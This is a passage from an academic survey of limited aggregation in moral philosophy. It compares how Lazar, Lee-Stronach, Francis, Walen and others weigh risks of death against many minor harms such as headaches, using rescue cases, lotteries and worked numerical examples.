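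Considering the skiers separately also has a strange result when there are many of them. With a hundred skiers, it is still 24 times as likely that none is innocent as that only one particular skier is. The bystander should therefore act as if none were innocent, although there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is.

Martin Smith keeps the ranked scores but would ignore possibilities because they are abnormal rather than because they are improbable. A fair lottery is unlikely to pick any given ticket, but it would not be abnormal if it did. On his view, a truly random risk of death would presumably keep its priority however small it was.

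### A limit to the badness of headaches

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics using orthodox expected utility theory. As Martin Smith explains their proposal, each additional headache makes an outcome worse by less than the one before, so the total badness of headaches approaches a limit, and a death is at least as bad as that limit. In Smith's illustration, one headache has a badness of 1, two have 1.5, three have 1.75, and so on, while a death has a badness of 2. The total for headaches never reaches 2, so a rescuer who is certain of the outcomes should always prevent the death. This shows that a reason can have finite weight even if no amount of some lesser good could outweigh it.

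Under risk, the gap between the limit and the badness of a death matters. On Smith's numbers, preventing a single headache would be better than removing a 49 per cent chance of death, since a death has a badness of 2 and 0.49 times 2 is 0.98. Smith uses these numbers only to show how the total can approach a limit, and someone who wanted to protect life would choose a much lower limit for headaches.

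Suppose a death has a badness of 1, and all headaches together always have a badness below 0.001. A rescuer can either remove a probability *p* of one death or prevent *n* headaches. Removing the risk is worth *p*, and preventing the headaches is worth some amount *h*(*n*) that is always less than 0.001. If *p* is 0.001 or more, removing the risk is better whatever *n* is. If *p* is smaller, a large enough number of headaches outweighs it. How large depends on how quickly the total approaches the limit. One formula that works is *h*(*n*) = 0.001 × *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000), which gives these results:

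| Risk of one death | Number of headaches that would outweigh it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 111,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Just over 1 million |
| 1 in 1,100 | Just over 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | No number |

This function produces a cut-off of one in a thousand, but smaller risks still count. For example, a one-in-a-million risk of death outweighs 500 headaches. The function also gives a sensible result in the case of Anne, the miner whose rescuers are 99 per cent sure that she is alive. Saving her is worth 0.99 in expectation, far more than curing any number of sore throats if these have the same limit as headaches. Enough sore throats could outweigh the rescue only if her chance of being alive fell below one in a thousand.

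The result depends on where the limit is. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach discusses a similar function on which saving a life is worth 10 and the value of curing headaches approaches 10 without reaching it. Curing enough headaches would then be better than any chance of saving a life short of certainty. For example, if curing some number of headaches is worth 9.95, it would be better than a 99 per cent chance of saving a life, which is worth 9.9. Huemer dismissed this option because the priority would hardly ever apply.

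A low limit avoids this but also reduces how much headaches can count against everything else. If a broken finger has a badness of 0.002, no number of headaches could outweigh one broken finger. Supporters of limited aggregation who think a headache is relevant to a broken finger would reject this.

### Whose headaches count for less

Martin Smith's main objection is that the proposal values different people's well-being differently. Under the formula above, a headache suffered alongside nine million others adds only a hundredth as much badness as a headache suffered alone, although it hurts just as much. Lee-Stronach similarly asks of his passengers why one person's pleasure should matter less because other people are enjoying the ride.

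The difficulty would remain under a different formula. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that, given modest assumptions, we cannot both treat an important good as superior to any amount of a trivial one and accept separability, the principle that in comparing two outcomes we may ignore people whose welfare and existence are the same in both. If nine million people will have headaches whatever the rescuer does, separability implies that those headaches should not affect whether she cures one more.

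Lee-Stronach shows that this creates a practical problem about which headaches to count. A donor can give $1,000 to a charity that will cure many headaches, or to one that distributes mosquito nets and has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life. On his numbers, curing the headaches is worth about 5 and the chance of saving a life is worth 0.1, so the donor funds the headache cures. The donor then gets another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the total, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so the donor should fund the nets. Otherwise, the donor should fund headache cures again.

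If the count restarts with each gift, then, oddly, giving the money in monthly instalments is worth more than giving it all at once, even if it cures the same headaches. But if the count never restarts, headaches that strangers cured centuries ago affect what the donor should do today.

Lee-Stronach tentatively proposes returning to claims, using Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims. The value of curing headaches has a limit only when the headaches compete with a much stronger claim, such as a claim to be saved from death. The count of headaches continues while the same person's life is at stake and restarts when a different person's life is at stake. This gives the donor a reason to stop neglecting someone who could have been saved from malaria. It also makes the value of curing a headache depend on who else needs help and whether the donor has already passed them over, so the values no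 longer come from a simple ranking of outcomes.

### A 99 per cent risk of death and a billion possible headaches

Lazar shows how a theory of claims can go wrong if it uses expected value without such a limit. The simplest extension of limited aggregation to risk that he considers compares claims only within each outcome, like the rule that let sore throats outweigh Anne's life.

Suppose a doctor can either save Xavier from a 99 per cent risk of death or spare each of a billion people a 10 per cent risk of a headache. Let a death count for 1,000,000 and a headache for 1. Treating Xavier is worth 990,000 (0.99 times 1,000,000). The headaches count for nothing in the 99 per cent of cases where he would otherwise die, but the expected 100 million headaches count in full in the 1 per cent where his life is not in danger. Preventing them is therefore worth 1,000,000 (0.01 times 100 million),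 so the doctor should leave Xavier untreated. Lazar's manuscript mistakenly gives the value of treating Xavier as 999,000, but this does not change the verdict.

The problem arises because the headaches count without limit whenever Xavier turns out to be safe. Multiplying values by probabilities does not cause it alone, since the function with a limit of 0.001 does this too and still favours Xavier by a wide margin. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's proposal prevents the problem, but only by limiting the badness of headaches even in outcomes where nobody's life is in danger.

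### Ranking outcomes instead of comparing claims

Someone who accepts Aggregate Relevant Claims can admit that a billion headaches are worse in total than one death and still prevent the death, because headaches are irrelevant when a life is at stake. Martin Smith points out that we can't give this explanation if we rank outcomes, since we must then rank a death as worse than any number of headaches. He leaves open whether decision theory can capture the reasoning of people who think morality sometimes requires us to choose the worse total.

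A ranking of outcomes also need not depend on who bears a risk. If each additional death is equally bad, saving the 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will select is 800 times as valuable as saving Ted, whether the lottery draws them from 1,600 people or eight million. On the same assumption, independent and shared risks of death count equally when the expected number of deaths is the same. A theorist who cares about how risks are distributed could include fairness in the description of each outcome, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do, but expected value theory doesn't require this.

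This lets us accept all three verdicts that Francis used against ex post views. Suppose that broken fingers, however many, are together less than a tenth as bad as a death. The rescuer should then stop both Fair Lottery and Unfair Lottery, since each carries a 99 per cent chance of a death. But in Single-Person Fair Lottery she may prevent the broken fingers, provided that ninety-nine million of them are more than one hundred-millionth as bad as a death. These verdicts no longer conflict, because a theory that ranks outcomes need not accept the individualist restriction.

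People with minor harms may still object. If the limit is 0.001 expected deaths, enough headaches can outweigh a one-in-a-million risk of death to one person. But if 1,000 people each face that risk, the expected number of deaths reaches the limit, and no number of headaches can outweigh it. Nobody is in greater danger than the one person was, so those with headaches could reasonably ask why they should never take priority just because more people are at risk.

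## Lazar's and Walen's ways of combining the two readings

If life takes priority over headaches because of what individual people can claim rather than how outcomes rank, then the theory has to account for risk through those claims. The ex ante and ex post readings do this in different ways, and each has trouble with some cases. Lazar combines them in a single principle, whereas Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, applies each to a different kind of case.

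### Maximise Satisfaction of Claims

Lazar starts with a principle for decisions under certainty, Maximise Satisfaction of Claims, which he adapts from Voorhoeve. He calls what a person stands to gain or lose an "interest", and keeps "claim" for an interest with special moral protection. Failing to serve such an interest wrongs the person who has it to some extent, even if it was right to help someone else. Voorhoeve uses "claim" more widely, so it is clearer to call Lazar's claims "protected claims". For a choice between two options, the principle has six clauses.

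1. A person's interest is the difference between how well she would fare under each option, adjusted if necessary for such things as how badly off she is.
2. A competing interest is relevant to hers unless its owner would have a duty to give way to her.
3. She has a protected claim unless she would have a duty to give way to all the relevant competing interests taken together.
4. A protected claim has the same weight as the interest behind it.
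5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of protected claims. Unprotected interests cannot outweigh them, however many there are.
6. If this leaves a tie, for instance because nobody has a protected claim, the rescuer may choose the option that produces the most well-being.

The third clause is the main departure from Voorhoeve, because it lets a group's claims together make another person's claim irrelevant. In his version, only a single person's claim can do this. Suppose Xavier can save either both his legs or one leg of each of several strangers. He need not give way to one stranger, but Lazar thinks he must if there are enough of them. Xavier then has no protected claim, although nobody in the group has as much at stake as he does. Headaches can never have this effect on someone whose life is in danger, because the second clause removes them first.

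This change helps answer an objection from John Halstead. Suppose a rescuer can help one of four groups, whose members face death, lost legs, lost fingers and headaches, and each harm is relevant only to the next one on the list. On Voorhoeve's view, if someone is in danger of death, the fingers are irrelevant, so the rescuer may have to save the legs. If nobody is, she may have to save the fingers instead. Halstead objected that on this view she should pay to find out whether she could save a life, even if she already knows she would not save it. Lazar replies that if a life is important enough to make someone give up a finger, and a certain number of legs outweigh a life, then that number of legs is important enough too. The rescuer should therefore save the legs whether or not anyone's life is at stake.

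Lazar's principle does not remove every such reversal. When fewer legs and very many fingers and headaches are at stake, nobody has a protected claim and the rescuer should cure the headaches. But if she can no longer save the fingers, she should save the legs. Lazar defends this by saying that treating the legs as protected would show disregard for the huge number of people about to lose their fingers.

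### Four requirements for decisions under risk

Critics of limited aggregation have argued for years that it breaks down under risk. Lazar turns their complaints into four requirements.

1. When people risk harms that are relevant to each other, many small risks can together outweigh a larger one. Suppose Xavier has an even chance of dying, and each person in another group has a one-in-ten-million chance. If the group has more than five million members, its expected deaths exceed one-half, and the rescuer should help the group.
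2. Some realistic chance of death, short of certainty, is high enough that no number of headaches can outweigh it. If Xavier has a 90 per cent chance of dying, the rescuer should help him.
3. If the chance of death is low enough, enough headaches can outweigh it. People take paracetamol or ibuprofen for a minor headache and then drive, although either drug can have rare side effects that might make them lose control and hit someone.
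4. It is sometimes permissible to begin a long series of such choices, even though someone will probably be seriously harmed in the end. Authorities plant trees beside highways because they look nice, and sooner or later one of those trees will contribute to a fatal crash.

Some opponents of aggregation want a stronger second requirement, which would rule out adding up headaches whenever it is likely that *someone* will die. The stronger version conflicts with the fourth requirement, which Lazar keeps, because a long enough series of small risks makes a death likely.

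| Requirement | Ex ante version | Ex post version |
|---|---|---|
| Small risks of death can outweigh a larger one | Fails | Meets |
| No number of headaches outweighs a high risk of death | Meets | Meets, according to Lazar |
| Enough headaches outweigh a low risk of death | Meets | Meets |
| A long series of low risks can be permissible | Meets | Fails |

The ex ante version of his principle fails because it requires the rescuer to help Xavier no matter how many deaths she expects in the other group, since each tiny risk is irrelevant to his 50% chance of death.

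The ex post version tests relevance by the harms that people may actually suffer, and then discounts those harms by their probability. It allows the rescuer to prevent enough headaches instead of removing one person's 1-in-100,000 risk of death. But suppose she has to decide in advance whether to make that choice 100,000 times, with a different person at risk each time. The series has one expected death. Anyone would have a duty to bear a headache to prevent that, so no headache gives anyone a protected claim, and the rescuer must reject the series. Lazar points out that a health service could then never spend money on minor ailments if the same money could save even one life.

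He thinks a defender might avoid the problem by judging a single act differently from a series of acts, though he calls this "drawing a long bow". Steuwer thinks the ex post version also fails the second requirement, citing the case of Anne, the trapped miner who is almost certainly alive. To measure a person's interest in a given outcome, Lazar asks how they would have fared if the rescuer had chosen differently, holding fixed any fact that would have affected the answer. If the team reaches Anne and finds her already dead, that fact stays fixed, so nothing competes with the sore throats in that outcome, and enough of them will outweigh her life.

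### How much risk a person must bear

To combine the two readings, Lazar starts by comparing two terrorist attacks, one on a subway station and one on an airport departure lounge. More people pass through the station, so the attack there puts more people at risk, but each person's risk is smaller. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it exposes 100,000 people to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, while the airport attack exposes 1,000 people to a 1-in-10 chance. Either attack would kill 100 people on average.

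Suppose a bystander could stop one of the attacks at some danger to herself. On a purely ex ante view, she might have to accept much more danger for the people at the airport, because each of them is at greater risk. Lazar thinks this difference in individual risk matters little, and that what matters is how much risk she has to bear to prevent 100 expected deaths. But if she could only prevent headaches, she would not have to accept a 90 per cent chance of death, however many she could prevent.

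In both answers, the bystander's own stake is her risk, while the stakes of the people she might help are the harms they could suffer. Lazar therefore tests for protected claims under risk by asking how much risk someone could be required to bear to prevent a given expected outcome.

His first hybrid principle, Hybrid I, applies this test to choices in which one group or the other will be at risk, but not both. Its clauses, paraphrased, are:

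1. A person's ex ante interest is the difference the choice makes to her expected well-being, with the same adjustments as before.
2. A person's ex post interest in a possible outcome is the difference between how she fares there and how she could have expected to fare under the other option. The same adjustments apply.
3. Two people's interests compete if one option is better for one of them and worse for the other.
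4. Someone's ex post interest is relevant to a competing ex ante interest unless the ex ante interest is great enough to create a duty to give way. At this stage, the possible harm counts in full.
5. The relevant ex post interests are then added together, each discounted by the probability of its outcome.
6. A person's ex ante interest gives her a protected claim unless she would have a duty to bear her risk to prevent that expected total of harm.
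7. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of protected claims, with each claim weighted by the size of the ex ante interest.
8. If there is a tie, the rescuer may choose the option with the greatest total expected well-being.

Suppose again that a death counts for 100 and a headache for 0.01. If Xavier has a 90 per cent chance of dying, his interest counts for 90. Anyone would have a duty to put up with a headache to spare him that risk, so the headaches are irrelevant and the rescuer must help him.

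If Xavier's chance of dying is only 1 in 10,000, his interest is 0.01, the same as that of someone who is certain to get a headache. People facing headaches would not have to give way to him, so their interests are relevant. Suppose ten million of them each have a 90 per cent chance of a headache. Lazar thinks a person must accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million expected headaches, so Xavier has no protected claim. The others have protected claims, and the rescuer should help them.

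Hybrid I also allows the rescuer to make this choice 10,000 times with different people. Each person whose life is at risk still faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk, so none of them gains a protected claim. The people with headaches lose their protected claims, because the series now has one expected death and each of them would have to put up with a headache to prevent it. Since nobody has a protected claim, the rescuer may decide by total well-being and prevent the headaches.

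The first requirement can still lead to inefficient rescues. Suppose a person has a duty to accept an even chance of death only if this would prevent at least 100 expected deaths. If the rescuer expects 99 deaths in a large group whose members each face a tiny risk, Xavier keeps his protected claim and nobody in the group has one. She must therefore remove Xavier's even chance of death, which prevents half an expected death, and leave the group's 99 expected deaths. Lazar says some philosophers may accept this inefficiency, but he does not.

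### Letting expected deaths defeat a claim

Hybrid II keeps the first six clauses and changes what happens to protected claims afterwards.

- Protected claims that the rescuer can satisfy together form a set.
- An ex post interest is relevant to a set unless its owner would have a duty to give way to the whole set.
- The relevant competing ex post interests, discounted and added together, defeat the set if they outweigh it by any amount.
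- The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of undefeated claims. If there are none, she may choose the option with the greatest total expected well-being.

Suppose Xavier has an even chance of death and ten million others each have a one-in-a-million chance. Lazar thinks Xavier would not have to accept his risk to prevent ten expected deaths, so Xavier has a protected claim. Under Hybrid I, the rescuer must help him. Under Hybrid II, the ten expected deaths among the others outweigh Xavier's half an expected death and defeat his claim, so the rescuer should help the others.

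For the same reason, Hybrid II favours the 800 New Yorkers in the lottery over Ted, and the eight million New Yorkers with a shared risk over the hundred Texans.

Steuwer suggests that his objection to the ex post version casts doubt on the hybrid, which has an ex post component. But the case of Anne does not seem to count against the hybrid. If she has a 99 per cent chance of being alive, her ex ante interest is 99. Hybrid II compares each sore throat with this interest before considering separate outcomes, so the sore throats are irrelevant and the team must try to save her.

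The principle protects statistical lives less when the alternative is preventing headaches. Suppose the rescuer can save either the 800 New Yorkers or ten million people who are certain to get headaches. Each New Yorker would have to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk to prevent so many headaches, and each person with a headache would have to put up with it to prevent 800 deaths. Nobody has a protected claim, so the rescuer may compare the totals. The headaches come to 100,000 and the deaths to 80,000, so she may let 800 people die. If each death counted for more, it would take more headaches to outweigh the deaths, but some number would always be enough.

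Lazar accepts this kind of result for one unknown person among a billion. He does not discuss Horton's finger-snapping cases, which appeared two years after his article.

In those cases, Hybrid II lets a million headaches outweigh one random death, whether the rescuer causes the death with one act or a million. Hybrid II therefore avoids a contradiction in Horton's corridor of buttons, but only because it no longer protects statistical lives from being outweighed by headaches.

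The answers also form a cycle. The rescuer should save the 800 instead of Ted, should save Ted instead of curing any number of headaches, and may cure ten million headaches instead of saving the 800. Lazar states Hybrid II only for choices between two options. If a rescuer applied it to all three options at once, the 800 would defeat Ted's claim, nobody else would have one, and she could cure the headaches and let everyone else die.

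Lazar protects only ex ante interests because he thinks claims concern the respect people owe each other, which depends on what they know. In his example, he could probably prevent a murder in Brazil by telephoning the right person, but he violates no duty by not calling, because he has no idea whom to call. The example gives limited support to Hybrid II, because the caller does not know how to help, whereas the rescuer in New York knows how to save 800 people and lacks only their names. Lazar says that this part of the view needs more argument.

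### The price of comparing a person with a group

Both hybrids violate the individualist restriction, because whether someone has a protected claim can depend on how many people are on the other side. Lazar thinks this is unavoidable. If only comparisons between single persons counted, someone would not be required to bear any more risk to save a billion people from an even chance of death than to save one person from it.

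He adds that a hybrid with the restriction would have to treat possible deaths in one of two bad ways. If each death counted in full, one person's one-in-a-billion risk of death would remove the protected claims of any number of people with likely headaches. If each death counted only at its discounted value, a billion people who each faced a one-in-ten-million risk would individually have too little at stake to make Xavier put up with a headache, even though the expected number of deaths would be 100.

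Dropping the restriction has a drawback even under certainty. Suppose the loss of a person's legs counts for 20. Seven people's legs then outweigh Xavier's life, by 140 to 100. In a second case, both groups are ten times larger, so either ten people will die or seventy will lose their legs. Suppose also that a person must give up her legs to save ten lives, but need not give up her life to save seventy people's legs. Only the ten people facing death then have protected claims, so the rescuer must save them, although the proportions are the same as in the first case. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, the rescuer would save the legs in both cases.

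Some philosophers think nobody ever has to die to save other people's legs, a view that Lazar leaves open. Combined with his principle, this view implies that enough legs can outweigh one life but no number of legs can outweigh ten lives.

### When people should waive their claims

Walen thinks we should not assume that one model of risk fits every case. Walen normally uses the ex post model, which applies when people know that an agent's choice affects people with conflicting interests. The ex ante model applies when everyone's claims favour the same act, or come close enough that those with conflicting claims should waive them for the sake of the others.

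Francis illustrates this with a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die, so a simple ex post view seems to forbid the programme. Yet for each child, the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Francis cites Walen's reply that people in this position would withdraw their claims against the risk, which leaves no objection to the vaccine.

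Frick reaches the same answer by using the ex ante reading everywhere, but then has to explain why the rescuer should not save Ted instead of the 800. Walen can avoid that problem because Ted and the New Yorkers have conflicting interests, and nobody selected in the lottery would have a duty to die for Ted. The table applies Walen's rule and Hybrid II to four cases.

| Choice | Hybrid II | Walen's rule |
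|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate the 100 million children or not | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
| Save Ted or the 800 New Yorkers | Save the 800 | Save the 800 |
| Prevent one random death among a million people, or a headache for each of a million others | May prevent the headaches | Apparently, prevent the death |
| Save the hundred Texans or protect the eight million New Yorkers | Protect New York | Probably save the Texans |

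In the third case, one group bears all the risk and another gets all the benefit, so their claims do not come close to aligning. The person who dies would have had no duty to give up her life to prevent headaches. Walen's rule therefore seems to require the ex post model, on which a certain death outweighs the headaches. If the same million people faced both the risk and the headaches, and each gained in expectation by taking the risk, the rule would instead favour curing the headaches. Under Hybrid II, who gets the benefit makes no such difference.

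A critic could reply that each person in the first group has only a one-in-a-million chance of death, and should waive her claim against so small a risk. Walen's rule gives different answers depending on whether she would be waiving protection from the risk or protection from death. Someone who always described it as protection from the risk would use the ex ante model in almost every case.

The fourth case depends on which ex post model Walen uses. Steuwer lists him among those who give a claim to "someone", whoever that turns out to be. On such a view, a 1-in-10,000 chance that anyone in New York dies produces only a very weak claim, which is irrelevant to the Texans' claims. Hybrid II avoids this difficulty with shared risks because it adds up the possible deaths once they pass the test of relevance.

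Lazar and Walen may also disagree about public policy. Walen thinks that an official who is only affirming that people's individual choices are permissible need not take a separate social view of the risk. He thinks that an official who regulates a problem that arises from many choices combined should treat the regulation as her own act, and assess it with whichever model suits the case.

Suppose millions of people drive to the shops for popcorn, and the expected harm to pedestrians slightly outweighs the drivers' total enjoyment. If each driver may still give some priority to her own pleasure, an official following Walen could allow the trips. Under Hybrid II, neither the drivers nor the pedestrians would have protected claims when the official considers all the trips together, so the official would compare total well-being and favour a ban.

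## Being counted and silencing others as separate powers of a claim

Lazar's Hybrid II protects the eight million New Yorkers instead of the hundred Texans, but only by letting the size of a group affect whether one person's claim has protection. Francis wants the same answer while keeping the individualist restriction. He starts from the observation that Aggregate Relevant Claims uses the word "strength" for three different things:

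- A claim's weight is how much it adds to the total, provided it is relevant. Francis calls this aggregative strength.
- Its power to count is its capacity to remain relevant when stronger claims compete with it. Francis calls this relevance-retaining strength.
- Its power to silence is its capacity to make weaker competing claims irrelevant. Francis calls this irrelevance-making strength.

Under certainty the three go together. Francis thinks they come apart under risk. On his view, a claim's weight and its power to silence depend on the person's expected loss, while its power to count depends on the worst harm the person might suffer. On the scale where a death has a strength of 100 and a headache 0.01, this gives the following values:

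| What the person faces | Weight | Power to count | Power to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of death | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| A certain headache | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A small chance of death adds no more to the total than a headache does, and it silences no more claims. But unlike a headache, it is counted when weighed against a certain death.

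### Why a small risk of death counts against a certain one

Francis bases his argument for this on the lottery that will pick 800 victims from eight million New Yorkers. He generalises the case from death to any harm.

1. Suppose that Ted is certain to suffer some harm, and that the lottery will inflict the same harm on 800 New Yorkers. The rescuer should protect the 800, because their claims are relevant and together outweigh Ted's.
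2. By the individualist restriction, the relevance of one New Yorker's claim cannot depend on whether the rescuer can help other people along with her. If Ann is one of the New Yorkers, her claim would therefore still be relevant to Ted's if she were alone in the lottery with the same 1-in-10,000 chance.
3. For the same reason, her claim remains relevant if the other New Yorkers share her risk, so that either all of them suffer the harm or none does.
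4. A claim against a small risk of a harm is therefore always relevant to a claim against the certainty of that harm, other things being equal.

Francis calls the conclusion Small Risks Are Relevant. A relevant risk can still be outweighed. If Ann were alone in the lottery, her claim would count against Ted's but be outweighed by 100 to 0.01. But eight million such claims together outweigh the claims of the hundred Texans.

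Several philosophers discussed so far would reject one of the first two steps. Steuwer denies that the rescuer should protect the 800. Frick can agree that she should, but would explain this by appeal to well-being rather than claims. Lazar rejects the individualist restriction.

The conclusion also conflicts with Voorhoeve's duty-of-rescue test if we apply the test to the risk itself, because Ann should surely accept a 1-in-10,000 risk to save Ted's life. Francis instead uses a test on which a claim is irrelevant only if appealing to it against the stronger claim would be disrespectful. He says that even if a rescuer would be wrong to protect the New Yorkers, she would not be disrespecting the Texans.

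That is plausible when eight million people are at risk. It is less plausible when Ann is the only one, since Ted might well resent a rescuer who even considered such a small risk to someone else. But the individualist restriction requires the same answer in both cases, so Francis cannot rely on the number of people at risk to make the appeal respectful.

### The four clauses

Francis calls his theory Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance. It has four clauses, paraphrased here:

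1. People have claims against being put at risk of harm. The weight of a claim and its power to silence match the person's expected loss of well-being, and its power to count matches the greatest harm the person might suffer.
2. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant if its power to count is great enough compared with the greatest power to silence among the claims that compete with it.
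4. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total weight of relevant claims.

The theory also explains why small risks of death do not silence broken fingers. Suppose a broken finger has a strength of 0.1, and a claim is relevant if its power to count is at least a tenth of the strongest opposing power to silence. In Unfair Lottery, Ted has a 99 per cent chance of death, so his power to silence is 99. A broken finger falls far short of a tenth of that, so the fingers do not count and the rescuer must stop the lottery. In Fair Lottery, each ticket holder has a one-in-100-million chance of death, and so a power to silence of 0.000001. The fingers therefore count, and together they outweigh the risks of death by 9.9 million to 99.

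On these numbers, a person's claim silences broken fingers only if their own risk of death is above 1 per cent. One person with a 2 per cent risk therefore takes priority over any number of broken fingers. A million people who each have a 0.5 per cent risk do not, although 5,000 of them can be expected to die, and a little over five million broken fingers would outweigh their claims. Francis accepts results of this kind, as he does in the case of in-flight entertainment.

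Francis's view leads to the same cycle as Hybrid II in choices between Ted, the 800 and the people with headaches. He does not treat such cycles as a special problem for his theory, because limited aggregation produces them even without risk.

The theory has advantages over some of its rivals. A child who gains in expectation from a risky vaccine has no claim against receiving it, so the few deaths that will follow do not rule out vaccinating 100 million children. Francis also considers the suggestion that, because the world is so chaotic, anything we do will eventually lead to someone's serious injury. If statistical deaths silenced lesser claims, moderate benefits might never count. On his view they still count, because an ordinary act makes little difference to any particular person's prospects.

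The first clause, however, seems to need revising, because almost any minor complaint carries a remote chance of death. Suppose a treatment would cure a person's headache and also remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal complication. The worst that might happen to this person is death, so under the current clause their claim counts against Ted's, and the weight of the headache is included. About 10,000 such claims would together outweigh Ted's life.

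A natural repair is to treat the headache and the chance of death as separate claims. The headaches are then irrelevant to Ted's claim, and it would take more than a trillion people to outweigh it, enough for the treatment to prevent more than one expected death.

Francis chose the details of his theory partly for simplicity. He gives no priority to identified people in a straight choice between equal harms, but says that a more complicated version could give them limited priority.

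### How to describe the people at risk

Any view that starts from each person's own chance of death must specify how to pick out the people. In the lottery with ten tickets, Ann has a one-in-ten chance of death, but "the person whose ticket the organiser will draw" is certain to die, and that person may be Ann. Francis's Superman case raises the same difficulty, and he notes that Anna Mahtani has found a similar one in the ex ante Pareto principle. She argues that the principle, as usually stated, is ill-defined because nothing determines which descriptions to use.

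The choice matters for Francis's case against ex post views because a description such as "the person who loses most" would reintroduce a strong claim into Fair Lottery.

He excludes such descriptions with what he calls the Coherence Requirement, which applies when the rescuer and everyone at risk have the same information. It imposes two conditions on the descriptions:

- Exactly one description must pick out each person who thinks they face a risk.
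- The claim attached to a description must agree with that person's own assessment of the risk.

These conditions leave only one possible set of claims, because any list of descriptions that meets them has one entry per person, with that person's own estimate. In the lottery with ten tickets, "the person whose ticket the organiser will draw" fails the second condition, because no ticket holder thinks she is certain to die.

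Francis supports the requirement with Voorhoeve's idea that a rescuer should imagine herself in each person's position in turn. He adds that contractualists care about the objections people can raise from their own standpoint. An ex post theorist could reply that the victim's standpoint after the draw, when she knows she has lost, matters too. Francis concedes that his appeal to contractualism does not settle when a person's complaint should be assessed.

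The condition about equal information is also hard to meet. A worker may know that a machine is faulty when the safety inspector does not, and a patient may have noticed symptoms she has not mentioned to her doctor.

Even when everyone has the same information, Francis's requirement leads to one of Frick's problems. In Rüger's case of 26 hostages in opaque boxes, firing at the box of ordinary glass is in every hostage's expected interest. So on Francis's view no hostage has a claim against firing, and the decision-maker must let the person inside die. Francis cannot appeal to objective chance, as Steuwer does, because his requirement ties claims to people's own assessments.

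### Groups that mix strong and weak claims

Francis's third clause compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side. This works well when everyone on a side faces the same harm, but Tomlin's problem arises when the harms differ.

Four harms that Hart uses illustrate the problem: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Each is half as weighty as the one before, so we can give them weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A harm is relevant to harms up to two places above it, so a lost finger counts against a lost limb or paraplegia but not against a death.

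Suppose one person in Group A will die and five people in Group B will each lose a limb. If a death has a weight of 8, a lost limb 2, and a lost finger 1, the rescuer should save Group B, by 10 to 8. Now add three people who will each lose a finger to Group A, and a billion such people to Group B. If the rescuer compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the three fingers in Group A count because they compete only with lost limbs, while the billion in Group B don't count because they compete with a death. Group A now wins by 11 to 10, although Group B gained far more people with the same injury. Tomlin objects that this violates the principle that equally strong claims deserve equal consideration, as van Gils (2019) explains in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*.

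The alternative is to compare every claim with the strongest claim in the whole choice. Suppose Group A contains 1,000 people who will lose a finger, and Group B contains 100 people who will become paraplegic. Group A wins by 1,000 to 400. Then someone who will otherwise die joins Group A. Losing a finger is irrelevant compared with dying, so the finger claims no longer count, even though the dying person is on their own side. Group A's total falls to 8, and the rescuer must switch to Group B. This violates another principle of Tomlin's, that adding a claim to a group should not make the group less worth choosing.

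In *Localized Restricted Aggregation*, Tadros (2019) avoids both results by allowing a claim to be irrelevant to one competing claim but relevant to another. On his view, smaller harms cannot count against preventing a much larger one. But they can counterbalance the other reasons for saving the person who faces the larger harm, and so help justify not saving that person.

Suppose Group A contains one person who will die and four who will lose a limb, and Group B contains three people who will become paraplegic and eight who will lose a finger. Both rules that Tomlin criticises exclude the fingers, and Group A wins by 16 to 12. If the fingers can cancel the four lost limbs, three cases of paraplegia remain against one death. Group B then wins by 12 to 8, without anyone counting a finger against a life.

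But the rescuer could also pair the claims differently. If she cancels the four lost limbs against two of the paraplegias, one paraplegia remains, which does not outweigh the death. The fingers are irrelevant to the death, so she should save Group A. Anyone who tests relevance claim by claim therefore needs a rule for pairing claims.

Van Gils proposes Sequential Claims-Matching, a rule he developed with Tomlin. The rescuer starts with the strongest claims overall and cancels equal claims on opposite sides. She then weighs any that remain against relevant claims from the other side, removes those that balance, and moves to the next strongest claim. In the example, two paraplegias cancel the death, two lost limbs cancel the third paraplegia, and the eight fingers outweigh the last two limbs, so Group B wins.

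Pairing is harder when claims do not cancel exactly. Van Gils thinks that if half of a strong claim is left over, weaker claims need only be relevant to that half. He points out that someone's sore throat might then outweigh the remaining thousandth of a very serious claim. Such leftovers would be common under risk, because claims discounted by probability will rarely balance exactly.

### Hart's defence of limited aggregation

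Van Gils's rule has a strange result in a case that Hart adapts from Horton. A hospital can send its resources to Ward A, where one patient will otherwise die, or to Ward B, where 1,000 patients will each lose a finger. It should choose Ward A. Before the resources arrive, 100 patients who will become paraplegic enter Ward A, and five who will lose a limb enter Ward B. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, the lost limbs outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the paraplegias, so the hospital switches to Ward B. The new arrivals turn the decision against Ward A, even though more of them entered Ward A and their injuries are worse.

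Van Gils is tempted to accept this, but Hart thinks no acceptable view can. Hart suggests pairing each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side, which he calls Match by Closeness. The five lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so they cancel some of the paraplegias, and nothing left in Ward B counts against the death. The hospital therefore stays with Ward A. Hart argues this is also more respectful. If the hospital cannot save someone from paraplegia, it is better to be able to tell her that it is saving others from paraplegia than that it is saving fingers.

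He thinks the other half of Horton's dilemma is unavoidable but harmless. The same four groups of patients can face each other in two ways:

| First choice | Second choice | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | The limbs and the fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | 100 paraplegias or 5 lost limbs | The death and the paraplegias |

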